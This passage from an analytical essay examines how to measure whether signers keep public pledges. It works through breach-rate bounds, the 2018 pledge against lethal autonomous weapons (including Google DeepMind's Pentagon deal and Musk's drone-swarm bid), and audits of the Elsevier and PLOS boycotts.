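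b/e ≤ breach rate ≤ (b + e − o)/e

A hypothetical letter has 2,400 signers, the number of individuals the Future of Life Institute counted at the launch of its 2018 pledge. The other numbers here are invented. Of the signers, 200 were exposed, the scorekeeper observed 50 of those, and 5 of the 50 were in breach. The lower limit on the breach rate among exposed signers is 5/200, or 2.5%, if none of the 150 unobserved signers were in breach. The upper limit is (5 + 150)/200, or 77.5%, if all of them were.

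Dividing the 5 breaches by all 2,400 signers gives a misleading breach rate of 0.2%, because it counts 2,200 people who were never tempted to break the pledge, and 150 whom nobody checked, as having kept it. The organisers could also lower this rate without any change in anyone's conduct, by collecting more signatures from people with no connection to weapons.

Dividing 5 by the 50 observed signers gives 10%, which is a fair estimate only if the observed signers resemble the rest. They may well not, because journalists look at famous signers first and signers with something to hide are harder to observe. If the scorekeeper had picked the 50 at random from the 200 and managed to check every one, the usual statistical margin would run from about 4% to 21%. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than 2.5% to 77.5% and takes the same number of checks.

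The width of the guaranteed range is (e − o)/e, the share of exposed signers whom nobody observed, and does not depend on the number of breaches found. To narrow the range to ten percentage points, the scorekeeper in the example would have to observe 180 of the 200 exposed signers. The value of e is often uncertain too. If there were 400 exposed signers, the same 50 observations and 5 breaches would give a range from about 1% to 89%.

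Royed faced a mild version of this problem. Royed could test 96.8% of the American pledges but only 88.4% of the British ones, because information about government action was easier to find in the United States. A critic could have attributed the main finding, that the British Conservatives kept more of their pledges than the American parties, to the missing cases. Royed therefore recalculated the figures as if every untested British pledge had been broken, and the Conservatives still came out ahead of the Republicans. Because under 12% of the British pledges were untested, this assumption could lower the Conservatives' result by less than 12 percentage points. In the invented letter the missing share is 75%, so the same check would overturn almost any favourable conclusion.

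The formula assumes that the scorekeeper has classified the observed signers correctly. If 2 of the 5 supposed breaches depend on a disputed reading of the pledge, it is better to publish the range twice, once with b = 3 and once with b = 5. A signer observed for one year out of eight shouldn't count as fully observed.

### What the signers would have done anyway

A perfect compliance record wouldn't show that the pledge had changed anyone's conduct. Most people who sign a promise to stay away from weapons work probably already dislike the idea, and all of them might have refused such work without signing.

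Research on election pledges gives some idea of how much this can inflate a track record. Some pledges are promises to keep things as they are, which Royed describes as fulfilled by doing nothing. Thomson and colleagues found 755 of these among the governing parties' pledges, and the parties had at least partly fulfilled 89% of them. For the remaining pledges, the figure works out at 56%. A promise not to do something one has never done is similarly easy to keep, so a high score on it should impress people less.

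To find out what a pledge changed, one needs to know how similar people behaved without it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 5 of 200 exposed signers went to work on autonomous weapons. If 6 of 200 comparable researchers who never signed did the same, the pledge can hardly have made much difference. If 40 did, it might have. To be comparable, the two groups would need to match in field, seniority, country and job offers, and also in how they felt about weapons before anyone asked them to sign. Those feelings drive people to sign, but a scorekeeper working from public biographies can't see them.

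An experiment would deal with this. The organisers could take a list of 4,000 researchers, invite a random half to sign, and years later compare everyone they invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone they didn't. Comparing only the signers with everyone else would bring back the original problem, because signers select themselves. But organisers generally want as many names as they can get, so they would be reluctant to leave half the list uninvited. Some of the uninvited researchers would also read about the pledge in the news and sign it anyway.

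Without an experiment, the most informative signers are probably those who used to do what the pledge rules out. If a researcher took military money for ten years, signed, and then stopped, her conduct changed, and the timing is at least consistent with the pledge being the reason. A signer who cites the pledge when turning down a recruiter also provides evidence. We would learn more about the pledge's effect from a few cases like these than from a thousand pacifists who had never taken military money.

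A pledge might also influence people who never signed it, for instance by making weapons work less respectable in a university department. Comparing signers with their non-signing colleagues would then understate the effect, since the pledge would have influenced both groups. A signer who gives up nothing to keep a promise has still kept it. The compliance record shows whether signers kept their word, which is worth knowing even when we can't determine the pledge's influence.

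### What an outcome record needs

Scoring a petition requires a named addressee, a definite demand, a deadline, and some way to tell the letter's effect from other causes. The first three show whether the demand was met, and the last is needed to judge whether the letter had anything to do with it.

A scorekeeper cannot look up the response to a letter that addresses no one, such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The petition in the 2018 weapons letter addresses governments, but it asks them to "create a future with strong international norms, regulations and laws". One reader might accept a United Nations resolution as a strong norm, while another might require a treaty with inspections. If the demand were more definite, the coding of election pledges would help, since an addressee can meet a request partly, as the Irish government did with the top rate of tax.

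Neither the 2018 petition nor the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence sets a deadline for governments to act. Without one, a petition can succeed at any time but never strictly fails, so its supporters can describe every year without a ban as continuing effort. The 2023 pause letter was more specific about timing, asking AI labs to stop "immediately" and for at least six months.

Even when the addressee does exactly what the signers wanted, the letter may not be the reason. The council may lower the speed limit because of the residents' petition, because it had already budgeted for new signs, or because of a crash in the next street. Election researchers can gauge how much would have happened anyway by looking at the pledges of parties that lost. Thomson and Costello found that opposition parties in Ireland had 38.4% of their pledges at least partly fulfilled, against 44.9% for governing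 parties. Crediting governing parties with the full 44.9% would therefore include many things that were probably going to happen anyway.

The yardstick is imperfect because governments sometimes adopt popular ideas from their opponents, so some opposition pledges came true because the opposition had made them. A petition can only work the same way, by getting its addressee to adopt an idea, so its influence is hard to separate from that of everyone else who wanted the same thing. A scorekeeper can check whether the addressee had announced the step before the letter appeared, whether officials mentioned the letter when they took it, and whether similar governments that received no such letter did the same. The last check is impossible for a petition addressed to every government.

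More signatures don't make up for this. A petition with one demand has one outcome whether 30 people sign it or 70,000, while each additional exposed signer of a pledge adds a case to the compliance record.

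## Has the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons been kept?

Before AI researchers promised anything about autonomous weapons, they twice asked other people to act. The 2015 letter, which the Future of Life Institute hosted, ended by calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed by the time of the announcement, according to Tegmark. The signers came closest to a pledge when they wrote that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons". This only describes what researchers want, so a signer who later became interested would have broken no promise.

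In August 2017 more than 100 founders and heads of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the countries negotiating under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. They implored those countries to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which doesn't mention a ban. The press release did mention one, as Fortune (2017) noted, and so did the headline of Conn (2017), *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. A track record based on this publicity would therefore include a demand that the founders hadn't quite signed.

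The UN talks were going slowly. The UN had cancelled the first meeting of its expert group, due that same month, because a few states hadn't paid their contributions. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge* (Meyer, 2018) reported that 26 countries had endorsed a ban by July 2018, but there was still no treaty. So the institute and the computer scientist Toby Walsh organised a pledge, which Tegmark described as AI leaders "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a news report republished by DSIAC, noted that the people involved had never before pledged individually not to develop such weapons. Conn wrote at the launch that the signers still hoped their example would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement.

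More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then. The Future of Life Institute's count has since reached 5,218 signatures.

### What the signers promised

The signers write that they "will neither participate in nor support" four activities involving lethal autonomous weapons: developing, manufacturing, trading and using them. Almost every term here needs some interpretation before anyone can check a signer's career against the pledge.

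The pledge defines lethal autonomous weapons as those "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's announcement has a fuller definition, which covers weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision to authorise lethal force. It excludes the drones of 2018, because people controlled them, and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. This fuller definition is probably the best one for judging whether the pledge has been kept, since the organisers published it on launch day. But people who signed later through the web form may never have seen it.

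Even the fuller definition leaves open what counts as the final decision. A commander who orders drones to attack three particular tanks has clearly made it. If she instead orders them to attack any soldier who enters a marked area over the next six hours, she has in a sense authorised lethal force, but the drones select who dies. The signers presumably meant to rule this out, because they also say that the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine. A military lawyer could still argue that the commander had made the decision.

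"Participate" is easier to judge than "support". An engineer who writes the targeting code participates in development, and a company that sells the finished weapon participates in trade. The pledge lists development, manufacture, trade and use, but not research, so a professor who publishes a method for recognising people from the air, and later finds that an arms company has adopted it, has probably kept the pledge. If she takes the company's money to adapt the method, she has broken it.

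Most accusations against signers depend on what "support" means. Read narrowly, it means helping a weapons programme with money, parts or advice while knowing what the help is for. Read broadly, it means doing anything that makes the weapons more likely, such as improving a general-purpose AI model that one's employer sells to an army. The broad reading would also include taxpayers in a country that builds these weapons. But "support" has to cover something that "participate" doesn't, most obviously knowing help from outside the programme, such as from an investor or a supplier. That seems the fairest reading, though a scorekeeper could prefer another without misreading the text.

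The pledge has no end date, no duty to report and no procedure for withdrawing. Conn's announcement describes the signers as "vowing never to develop" the weapons. The word "never" doesn't appear in the promise itself, but a promise with no end date normally lasts until whoever made it withdraws it.

The promise probably doesn't lapse once there are laws against autonomous weapons, although one phrase could be read that way. After calling for strong international norms, regulations and laws against the weapons, the signers write, "These currently being absent, we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard". This reads more like a reason for promising than a condition, because there is no "until" or "unless". Even if it is a condition, a weak law wouldn't satisfy it, such as one that permits autonomous weapons as long as an officer supervises them. A strict international ban would satisfy it,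 but would also forbid most of what the signers promised not to do, so the lapse would matter mainly if governments banned the use of these weapons but not their development.

Nothing has happened that could cause the pledge to lapse for American signers. Congress had still not passed limits on military AI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

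### Google DeepMind

People argue most about Google DeepMind's record. Conn's announcement lists it among the signers, but not its parent, Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research, which the pledge hadn't originally covered. It seems reasonable to hold the merged group to the pledge, since it kept DeepMind's name and its chief executive, Hassabis, but a scorekeeper should state that judgement openly.

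People also tend to confuse this pledge with two other promises. According to Hassabis, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement specified that no DeepMind technology would be used for military or intelligence purposes. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the company until June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google itself made the other promise in June 2018, after employees had protested for months over Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It published principles in which it refused to pursue many kinds of weapons and surveillance, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. These principles ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, whether or not a human controlled them, so they were much broader than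 the pledge DeepMind signed six weeks later.

Google withdrew that promise on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots and found that Google had removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The new version commits Google to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Asked about the change, Google referred reporters to a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. Fortune (2025) reported that they wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together.

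Deleting the company policy didn't break the 2018 pledge, since Google could drop the passage without ever working on autonomous weapons. But the deletion removed a rule that would have helped DeepMind keep its promise, and made it more likely that the promise would be tested.

The pledge was tested in late April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* described this wording as advisory and noted that nobody had defined "appropriate". The government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. An anonymous source in Engadget's *Google and the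 Pentagon sign classified deal* said Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models. The day before the news broke, more than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse.

Google confirmed and defended the deal. "We support government agencies across both classified and non-classified projects," the company said in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google also said it was proud to be one of several companies providing such services.

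The contract's wording is weaker than the pledge, so the Pentagon could comply with it fully and still use Gemini in a way that DeepMind pledged not to support. For example, an officer might supervise fifty drones on a screen, with the power to call them off, while the drones choose whom to attack. The Pentagon could call this appropriate human oversight, but if no person authorises each killing, the drones are lethal autonomous weapons under the organisers' definition.

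This makes a breach possible, but there is no public evidence of one. Nobody outside the government appears to know whether the Pentagon has used Gemini in such a weapon.

There is also some evidence in Google's favour. In January 2026 the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms. It was among the successful entrants but withdrew on 11 February. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. This is the kind of refusal that would count towards a track record, because Google gave up a real opportunity. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, because neither the official explanation nor Bloomberg's account of the records mentions the pledge, and Google had been willing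 to apply.

University College London also signed, but it has thousands of academics, and it isn't clear that its signature binds all of them. If one robotics professor there took a contract to develop an autonomous weapon, some people would say the university had broken its pledge, while others would blame the professor. The pledge has no rule for such cases, so a scorekeeper would have to decide in advance whose conduct counts as an organisation's.

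### What would prove a breach?

Turner thinks there is already enough evidence to judge the signers at Google. In a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he argues that they are trying to build the world's best AI for a company that supplies it to a military that wants autonomous weapons. Google has given up its ability to restrict how the military uses the AI, and the signers have chosen to stay and keep building it. To Turner, this looks like supporting the weapons' development. He anticipates the objection that failing to prohibit something isn't the same as supporting it, and replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

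Turner has a point that someone who arranges not to find out what a customer does with a product can't then use ignorance as a complete defence. But his argument needs the broad reading of "support", which would also cover much other work. Google also releases AI models called Gemma under an open licence, and any army can download them. If supplying a general-purpose model that might end up in a weapon breaks the pledge, then every signer who has worked on a freely available model has broken it too. Turner could reply that the Pentagon has made its interest in autonomous weapons plain, so signers who help it do so more knowingly. That's a fair distinction, but the case then depends on what each signer knew and contributed, and an employer's contract can't establish either.

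Showing convincingly that an individual signer broke the pledge would require evidence about the weapon, the signer's work and what the signer knew. A test report or procurement document might show that a system attacks people without anyone authorising it. A patent, work record or colleague's testimony might connect the signer to that system, and emails or meeting notes could show that the signer knew its purpose. A biologist at Google who uses AI to study proteins hasn't supported a weapon just because another division sold the Pentagon access to Gemini.

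Classified work hides all of this evidence. The full details of Google's contract are classified. Gemini runs on networks with no connection to the public internet, so Google can't see what users ask it or what they do with the answers. Those networks carry ordinary planning work as well as weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), so Gemini's presence on them reveals little about its use. Engineers with security clearances can't discuss what they have worked on. An engineer without a clearance who has spent years improving Gemini's ability to interpret images may not know whether she has contributed to a weapon. Asking signers whether they have kept the pledge would therefore reveal some breaches at best.

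Secrecy shields signers who have broken the pledge and prevents the others from proving that they have kept it. DeepMind can no longer be sure whether it is keeping its promise. That is a serious criticism of an organisation that signed the pledge, but it is different from saying that DeepMind broke it.

### Hassabis, Dean and Musk

Hassabis signed both the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge. His documented conduct since then consists mainly of the February 2025 blog post and his explanations of it. A columnist in Business Standard wrote that month that his promise "hasn't counted for much". In a later interview Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner rightly finds hard to reconcile with a post announcing changes to them. Turner also reports that Hassabis defended Google's position by saying it had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail.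 This suggests that he no longer supports a blanket refusal to work on weapons, but the 2018 pledge never required one, and none of this conduct amounts to work on an autonomous weapon.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) linked the changes to delayed models and departing researchers, and mentioned employees who had publicly resigned over the Pentagon deal.

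Dean had signed the 2018 pledge too, and he is the clearest example of a signer who still had it in mind years later. He shared it again on X in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*. In March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. He stayed at Google for more than three months after the company signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

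Turner had lunch with Dean in March and wanted him to threaten to resign. Turner guesses that Dean never did, because he would have expected a threat to produce some binding limits in the contract. The pledge commits signers not to take part in or support the weapons, but it doesn't require them to prevent other people's contracts. Turner's argument that Dean had to leave is stronger, though it works only if staying counted as support.

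When Dean left, Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean left with three colleagues to found a company that automates scientific experiments. Field (2026), in *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*, quotes two outside observers who thought the deal might have contributed to his departure, though neither claimed to know.

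If Turner's original argument was right, Turner's revised verdict is too generous to Dean, because a promise not to do something can't be kept retroactively. If working on Gemini after April supported autonomous weapons, Dean broke his pledge for three months and stopped in August. If it didn't, he was keeping the pledge all along, and leaving made no difference to his record. A scorekeeper should record the departure and its date, and leave the motive blank unless Dean explains it.

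Musk has more control than a Google engineer, who can't choose the company's customers. He runs SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI and can largely choose what they work on. On 16 February 2026 Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that both companies had entered the drone-swarm contest that Google was leaving. Reuters couldn't independently confirm the story, and neither Musk's companies nor the Pentagon office running the contest had replied to its questions when Singh wrote its report.

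Tangermann, in *Getting Swarmer*, accused Musk of trying to build the "killer drones" he had once opposed. Whether that is fair depends on what the contest asks companies to build, which is an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a group of unmanned vehicles. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), one official says the software will "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles. Another insists that a human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing. A human gives the orders in this description, so the software need not be an autonomous weapon.

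Other details are less reassuring. The final phases of the contest include finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The software must also keep working when it loses its connection to the operator. One example order in the contest rules, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If enemy jamming then cuts the connection and something crosses the line, the software might have to decide whether it is a threat and what to do about it. If the software then killed someone without checking with a person, it would meet the organisers' definition.

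The extent of a company's involvement matters. The Decoder reported that OpenAI joined the contest through a partner and limited its contribution to functions such as voice control, with no part in choosing targets. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the whole project.

If the reports are right, Musk is an exposed signer, someone with a real opportunity to break the pledge, and the case against him is the strongest against any prominent signer whose conduct the press has examined. The case is still incomplete, because entering a contest shows only that his companies wanted the work, and taking part in its later phases would show only that they had done some of it. Establishing a breach would also require evidence that the software could choose and kill a person without human authorisation, or that his companies knowingly worked towards that. The scorekeeper's entry for Musk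 should therefore read "disputed", with a note that the companies had not replied when Reuters reported the story.

### The other signers

For nearly everyone else on the list, there is no record of whether they kept the pledge. Journalists and former colleagues have looked at a few famous people, mostly at Google and in Musk's companies, but nobody seems to have checked the rest systematically. The Future of Life Institute verifies signatures, which confirms that people signed but not what they did afterward.

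So few signers have been checked that the breach rate among those who had a chance to break the pledge could be almost anything. A useful check wouldn't be very difficult to start. Two researchers could draw a random sample of a few hundred names, identify as many people as possible, and search for their patents, research grants, employers and published defence contracts. They could then ask the people in the sample whether anyone had offered them work on autonomous weapons and how they had responded. Signers with common names would be hard to identify, and the researchers couldn't see classified work. But they would learn roughly how many signers had a chance to break the pledge, which nobody seems to know.

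### Was the aim to stigmatise the weapons?

Some defenders of the pledge might say that counting breaches is the wrong test, because its purpose was to make these weapons shameful. The signers did write that "stigmatizing and preventing" an arms race should be a high priority, and Tegmark compared AI weapons to bioweapons at the launch, calling them disgusting. On this view, the pledge wouldn't be a failure if armies and companies had become embarrassed to be associated with the technology, even if a few signers ended up at defence contractors.

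A scorekeeper could look for growing stigma, which should lead companies to turn down profitable work, attach conditions to what they accept, or conceal their involvement. There are a few signs of this. Google left the swarm contest after an ethics review, and OpenAI kept its contribution away from target selection. Even Google's permissive contract includes a sentence disowning autonomous weapons without human oversight, which would be odd if nobody objected to them. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind staff in Britain who want a union have asked for the old weapons commitment back.

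The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. Google deleted its promise not to build weapons and publicly defended the change. The Pentagon openly advertised its swarm contest, a senior official praised its effect on lethality, and several leading AI companies entered. The Pentagon also requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 financial year, The Next Web reported. Government support for a ban has barely grown. Twenty-six countries had endorsed one when the pledge was launched, and the pledge's own page now lists 30.

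Even if the stigma were obvious, it would be hard to credit the pledge for it, because researchers were already shaming institutions before the pledge existed. Earlier in 2018, dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its reported work with a defence company, according to Meyer. The university denied working on killer robots and promised not to research autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". At around the same time, protests by Google's employees forced the company to let its Maven contract expire. Pentagon officials were still hesitant to rely on Google in 2026 because of those protests, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. This is good evidence that pressure from researchers can have lasting effects, but the officials did not mention the pledge.

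To measure the pledge's own effect on stigma, the organisers would have needed a baseline. They could have asked a sample of AI researchers in 2018 whether they would accept work on autonomous weapons and how much extra pay it would take, then repeated the survey every few years. Without such surveys, a defender of the pledge can cite each refusal as a success and each new contract as a reason stigma is needed.

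The stigma defence also doesn't release the signers from their promise. They could have declared autonomous weapons disgusting, which would have been enough for Tegmark's comparison with bioweapons. They added a promise about their own conduct, presumably because it would carry more weight, but it does so only while people believe the signers mean it. Turner argues that when prominent signers appear to ignore their pledge without consequences, everyone who negotiates with them learns to discount the next one. If he's right, the stigma depends on the signers' compliance record, which people making this defence would rather not count.

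## Which other pledges by scientists have been checked, and with what result?

The best check so far on a pledge by scientists is of a boycott of Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of scientific journals. The boycott, called The Cost of Knowledge, grew out of a blog post attacking Elsevier that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in January 2012. The boycotters objected to Elsevier's subscription prices, its sale of journals in large bundles full of unwanted titles, and its attempts to restrict the free exchange of research. Four years later, three psychologists at the University of Leuven checked what roughly a thousand signatories had done since signing.

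Signers of the boycott could promise not to publish in Elsevier journals, not to referee for them, or not to do editorial work for them, such as sitting on a journal's board. They didn't have to make all three promises. Refereeing means reading other people's submissions and advising the editor whether to accept them, which academics mostly do unpaid.

Outsiders can check whether a signer has published with Elsevier or served on one of its editorial boards, but usually not whether the signer has refereed for it. A published paper carries its authors' names, the name of the journal and usually the date the journal received the manuscript. Journals also print the names of their editorial boards. When the whole board of the Elsevier journal Lingua resigned in 2015 and started a rival called Glossa, everyone in the field could see it. But journals normally keep their referees anonymous. Only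 Elsevier could look up which signers had refereed for it, and a signer who had broken the promise not to referee would have little reason to mention it.

The boycott was unusually easy to follow because the list of signers was public, with names, affiliations and fields. Shieber (2012), in *The “Cost of Knowledge” boycott trajectory*, used a small program to record the daily totals from the website. Several hundred people a day signed at first, then about a hundred. The list passed 10,000 on 23 April 2012 and eventually reached nearly 16,000.

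### The Elsevier audit

Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked only the promise not to publish, which more than 80% of the signers had made. They don't explain why they left out the promise not to referee, but they couldn't have checked it anyway because referees are anonymous. Tracing people was slow, so they covered only chemistry and psychology, each with about 500 signers.

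The researchers compiled each person's publications from sources including Google Scholar, ResearchGate, LinkedIn, Elsevier's own database and personal websites. They then compared the date a journal received each paper with the date the author signed. The boycott's website had no exact dates for the earliest signers, so the researchers gave them all one later date, which excused any paper submitted between the actual signing and that date. They also excused papers with no submission date, even where it was "fairly obvious" that the signer had broken the promise. They ignored conference abstracts and proceedings.

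Of the signers, 23% had published in at least one Elsevier outlet since signing, and 37% had published only elsewhere. No publications since signing were found for another 19%, and 21% could not be identified.

The figure people quote from this study is that 38% of the signers who published broke the promise (23 of 60). It rightly leaves out signers who published nothing, since their promise was never tested. Dividing by everyone in the sample would give 23%.

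The unidentified signers are a bigger problem, but the bounds formula used earlier for an invented letter can account for them. If they all went on publishing, and the researchers classified everyone else correctly, the breach rate for these two fields was between 28% (23/81, if none of the unidentified signers published with Elsevier) and 54% (44/81, if all of them did). That range is fairly wide, but it rules out both "nearly everyone kept the promise" and "nearly everyone broke it". No one can say anything this definite about the 2018 weapons pledge.

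Heyman and colleagues thought 38% was "too pessimistic", mainly because a scientist doesn't always choose where to submit a joint paper. In psychology and chemistry, the first and last authors usually decide. Signers were neither first, last nor sole author in 46% of cases in psychology and 65% in chemistry. Some may also not have realized that Elsevier owned a journal. It had bought Cell Press, whose journals Cell and Neuron don't look like typical Elsevier titles. Others may have thought the boycott didn't apply to Elsevier journals that were free to read.

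These are reasons to think better of the signers, but most of them don't show that the signers kept their promise. Every author is supposed to approve the choice of journal, and a co-author who objects can take her name off the paper. That is a lot to ask of a junior chemist who has spent two years on the experiments, though it is what she promised. A few signers foresaw this difficulty and wrote an exception into their pledge, for example because they might not always choose the journal, and they should be judged by their own wording. For the rest, it would be most informative to publish two rates, one for all papers and one for papers on which the signer was the sole, first or last author. The study gives only the rate for all papers.

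The 38% figure may also be too low. The audit covers at most four years of a promise with no end date, and it misses every paper that Elsevier's journals rejected or were still considering. If those journals rejected every manuscript a chemist sent them and she then published elsewhere, the audit would count her as having kept the promise.

In chemistry, 29% of signers had published with Elsevier, compared with 17% in psychology. These are shares of all the signers in each field, so they shouldn't be compared with the 38%. Chemists might have been less committed, had fewer good journals to choose from, or been on more papers with more co-authors. Given the difference between these two fields, it would be rash to apply the 38% to mathematicians, whose quarrel with Elsevier started the boycott.

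The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show what the pledge changed. Similar chemists and psychologists who never signed could serve as one, since their publications are public and tracing them would take about as long as the original audit.

Heyman and colleagues explain the breaches as a social dilemma. Each signer does best if everyone else boycotts Elsevier while she keeps publishing in its prestigious journals, because she gets the career benefit while the others pressure the publisher. This seems right, and it makes the promise not to publish a harder test than most, because the signers who kept it gave up publications that their employers reward. From their sample, the researchers estimated that about 5,000 people across all fields were clearly keeping the promise, a number they called "a drop in the ocean".

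### The Public Library of Science

Biologists had tried a more drastic boycott eleven years before. In 2000 Harold Varmus, Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen circulated an open letter calling for a free online library of research in medicine and the life sciences. Its signers pledged that from September 2001 they would "publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only those" journals that let anyone distribute their research papers freely within six months of publication. PLOS's *Early history* reproduces the text. (PLOS is the organisation that grew out of the letter.)

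This pledge is better drafted than most of the AI letters. It specifies definite acts and a start date, and a journal either meets its condition or doesn't. But hardly any journals met it. On 31 August 2001, the day before the boycott was due to start, Harnad (2001), in *Update on Public Library of Science Initiative*, counted more than 26,000 signatures but only about half a dozen journals that fully complied and another half a dozen that partly did. There were perhaps 6,000 refereed biomedical journals. Any signer could still have kept the promise by publishing only in journals that complied, but for a young biologist that might have meant not publishing at all.

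The organisers backed down the same day. In a message to the signers, PLOS (2001) acknowledged that there weren't enough complying journals to publish all the signers' work. It asked them to "make every effort" to use such journals, and otherwise to choose the closest available option. Genetics, for example, had partly complied by letting readers search its full text on a public site, but it kept the articles on its own site. A signer who sent a paper there in 2002 would have broken the pledge but followed the organisers' advice.

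It isn't clear that the organisers could release anyone from the pledge. More than 26,000 people had signed the version that said "only" when ten of them suggested something weaker. Nearly 34,000 scientists from 180 countries eventually signed, according to Chenette's *Twenty years of PLOS One* (2026), so several thousand must have joined after that suggestion. These later signers may have thought they were promising to boycott most of the journals in their field, or only to do their best, so an auditor would have to score them against both versions.

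*Publication Behaviors of the Signers of the Public Library of Science*, a master's paper that the University of North Carolina put online in 2010, found that the professors it sampled had, overall, adhered to the pledge, with similar trends in medicine and biology. The author took a stratified random sample of professors in those two fields from the 3,741 signers in the United States, drawing separately from different groups so that each was represented. The author then searched for their publications from 2001 to 2007, mainly in the lists in their posted CVs, and used two directories to classify each journal as open access or not.

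Ganley (2013) gave a different account, writing in *A Lot Can Happen in a Decade*, an article for the tenth anniversary of the journal PLOS Biology, that "many scientists did not follow through on their initial pledges". This is weak evidence, because Ganley gives no figures and was an editor at PLOS, which presented itself as the remedy. But it fits with how publishers responded to the letter: the vast majority had refused its request and were still refusing in 2005, according to an unsigned editorial, *Meeting the Needs of Different Research Communities* (2005). Professors who kept to the original wording would have been confined to a small group of journals for most of the period that the audit covers.

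The most likely explanation is that the audit measured something easier than the pledge. One of its directories, Sherpa RoMEO, records whether publishers allow authors to post copies of their own papers. The signers had demanded that journals release their whole contents within six months, and a journal can allow authors to post their papers without doing that. The audit also looked only at where professors published, not at whether they refereed, edited or subscribed. The results suggest that the sampled professors tended to publish in relatively permissive journals, but most of them probably didn't keep their promise.

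Both audits used public lists of names and papers that anyone could look up. The Elsevier result is more trustworthy because whether Elsevier publishes a journal is a simple fact, while the other audit used "open access" as a proxy for a condition with several parts.

### Nature Machine Intelligence

Machine learning researchers have a strong tradition of free publication. In 2001 the editorial board of the journal Machine Learning resigned together and founded a free alternative, and the field's main conferences let anyone read their papers for free. So when the publisher Springer Nature announced a subscription journal called Nature Machine Intelligence, many researchers promised not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reports that more than 2,500 had signed by 9 May 2018. *Why are AI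 Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) quotes a report in Science that about 3,000 had signed six days later, most of them academic computer scientists.

The journal launched in January 2019 as planned. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the signers with its authors. This is odd, because checking a boycott of one journal would be easier than the Elsevier audit, which concerned a publisher with thousands. A couple of research assistants could go through the journal's full author list in a few weeks.

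The assistants would start with a saved copy of the signature list and the names on every paper since the first issue. A program could find the matches, but someone would have to confirm each one from a home page or researcher identification number, because many people in machine learning share a name. The assistants would then check that the author had signed before the journal received the paper, and note the author's position, as the Leuven psychologists did. Opinion pieces should go in a separate column, since some signers might think they hadn't promised to withhold short commentaries.

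It is harder to decide which signers might otherwise have published in the new journal. Any machine learning researcher could have submitted a paper, but many publish only at conferences and would never have considered a Nature journal. Counting all 3,000 signers would therefore make the breach rate look tiny. A better group would be the signers who published in another selective, general science journal after January 2019, because they evidently wanted that kind of audience. It would also help to know how often similar researchers who hadn't signed published in the new journal.

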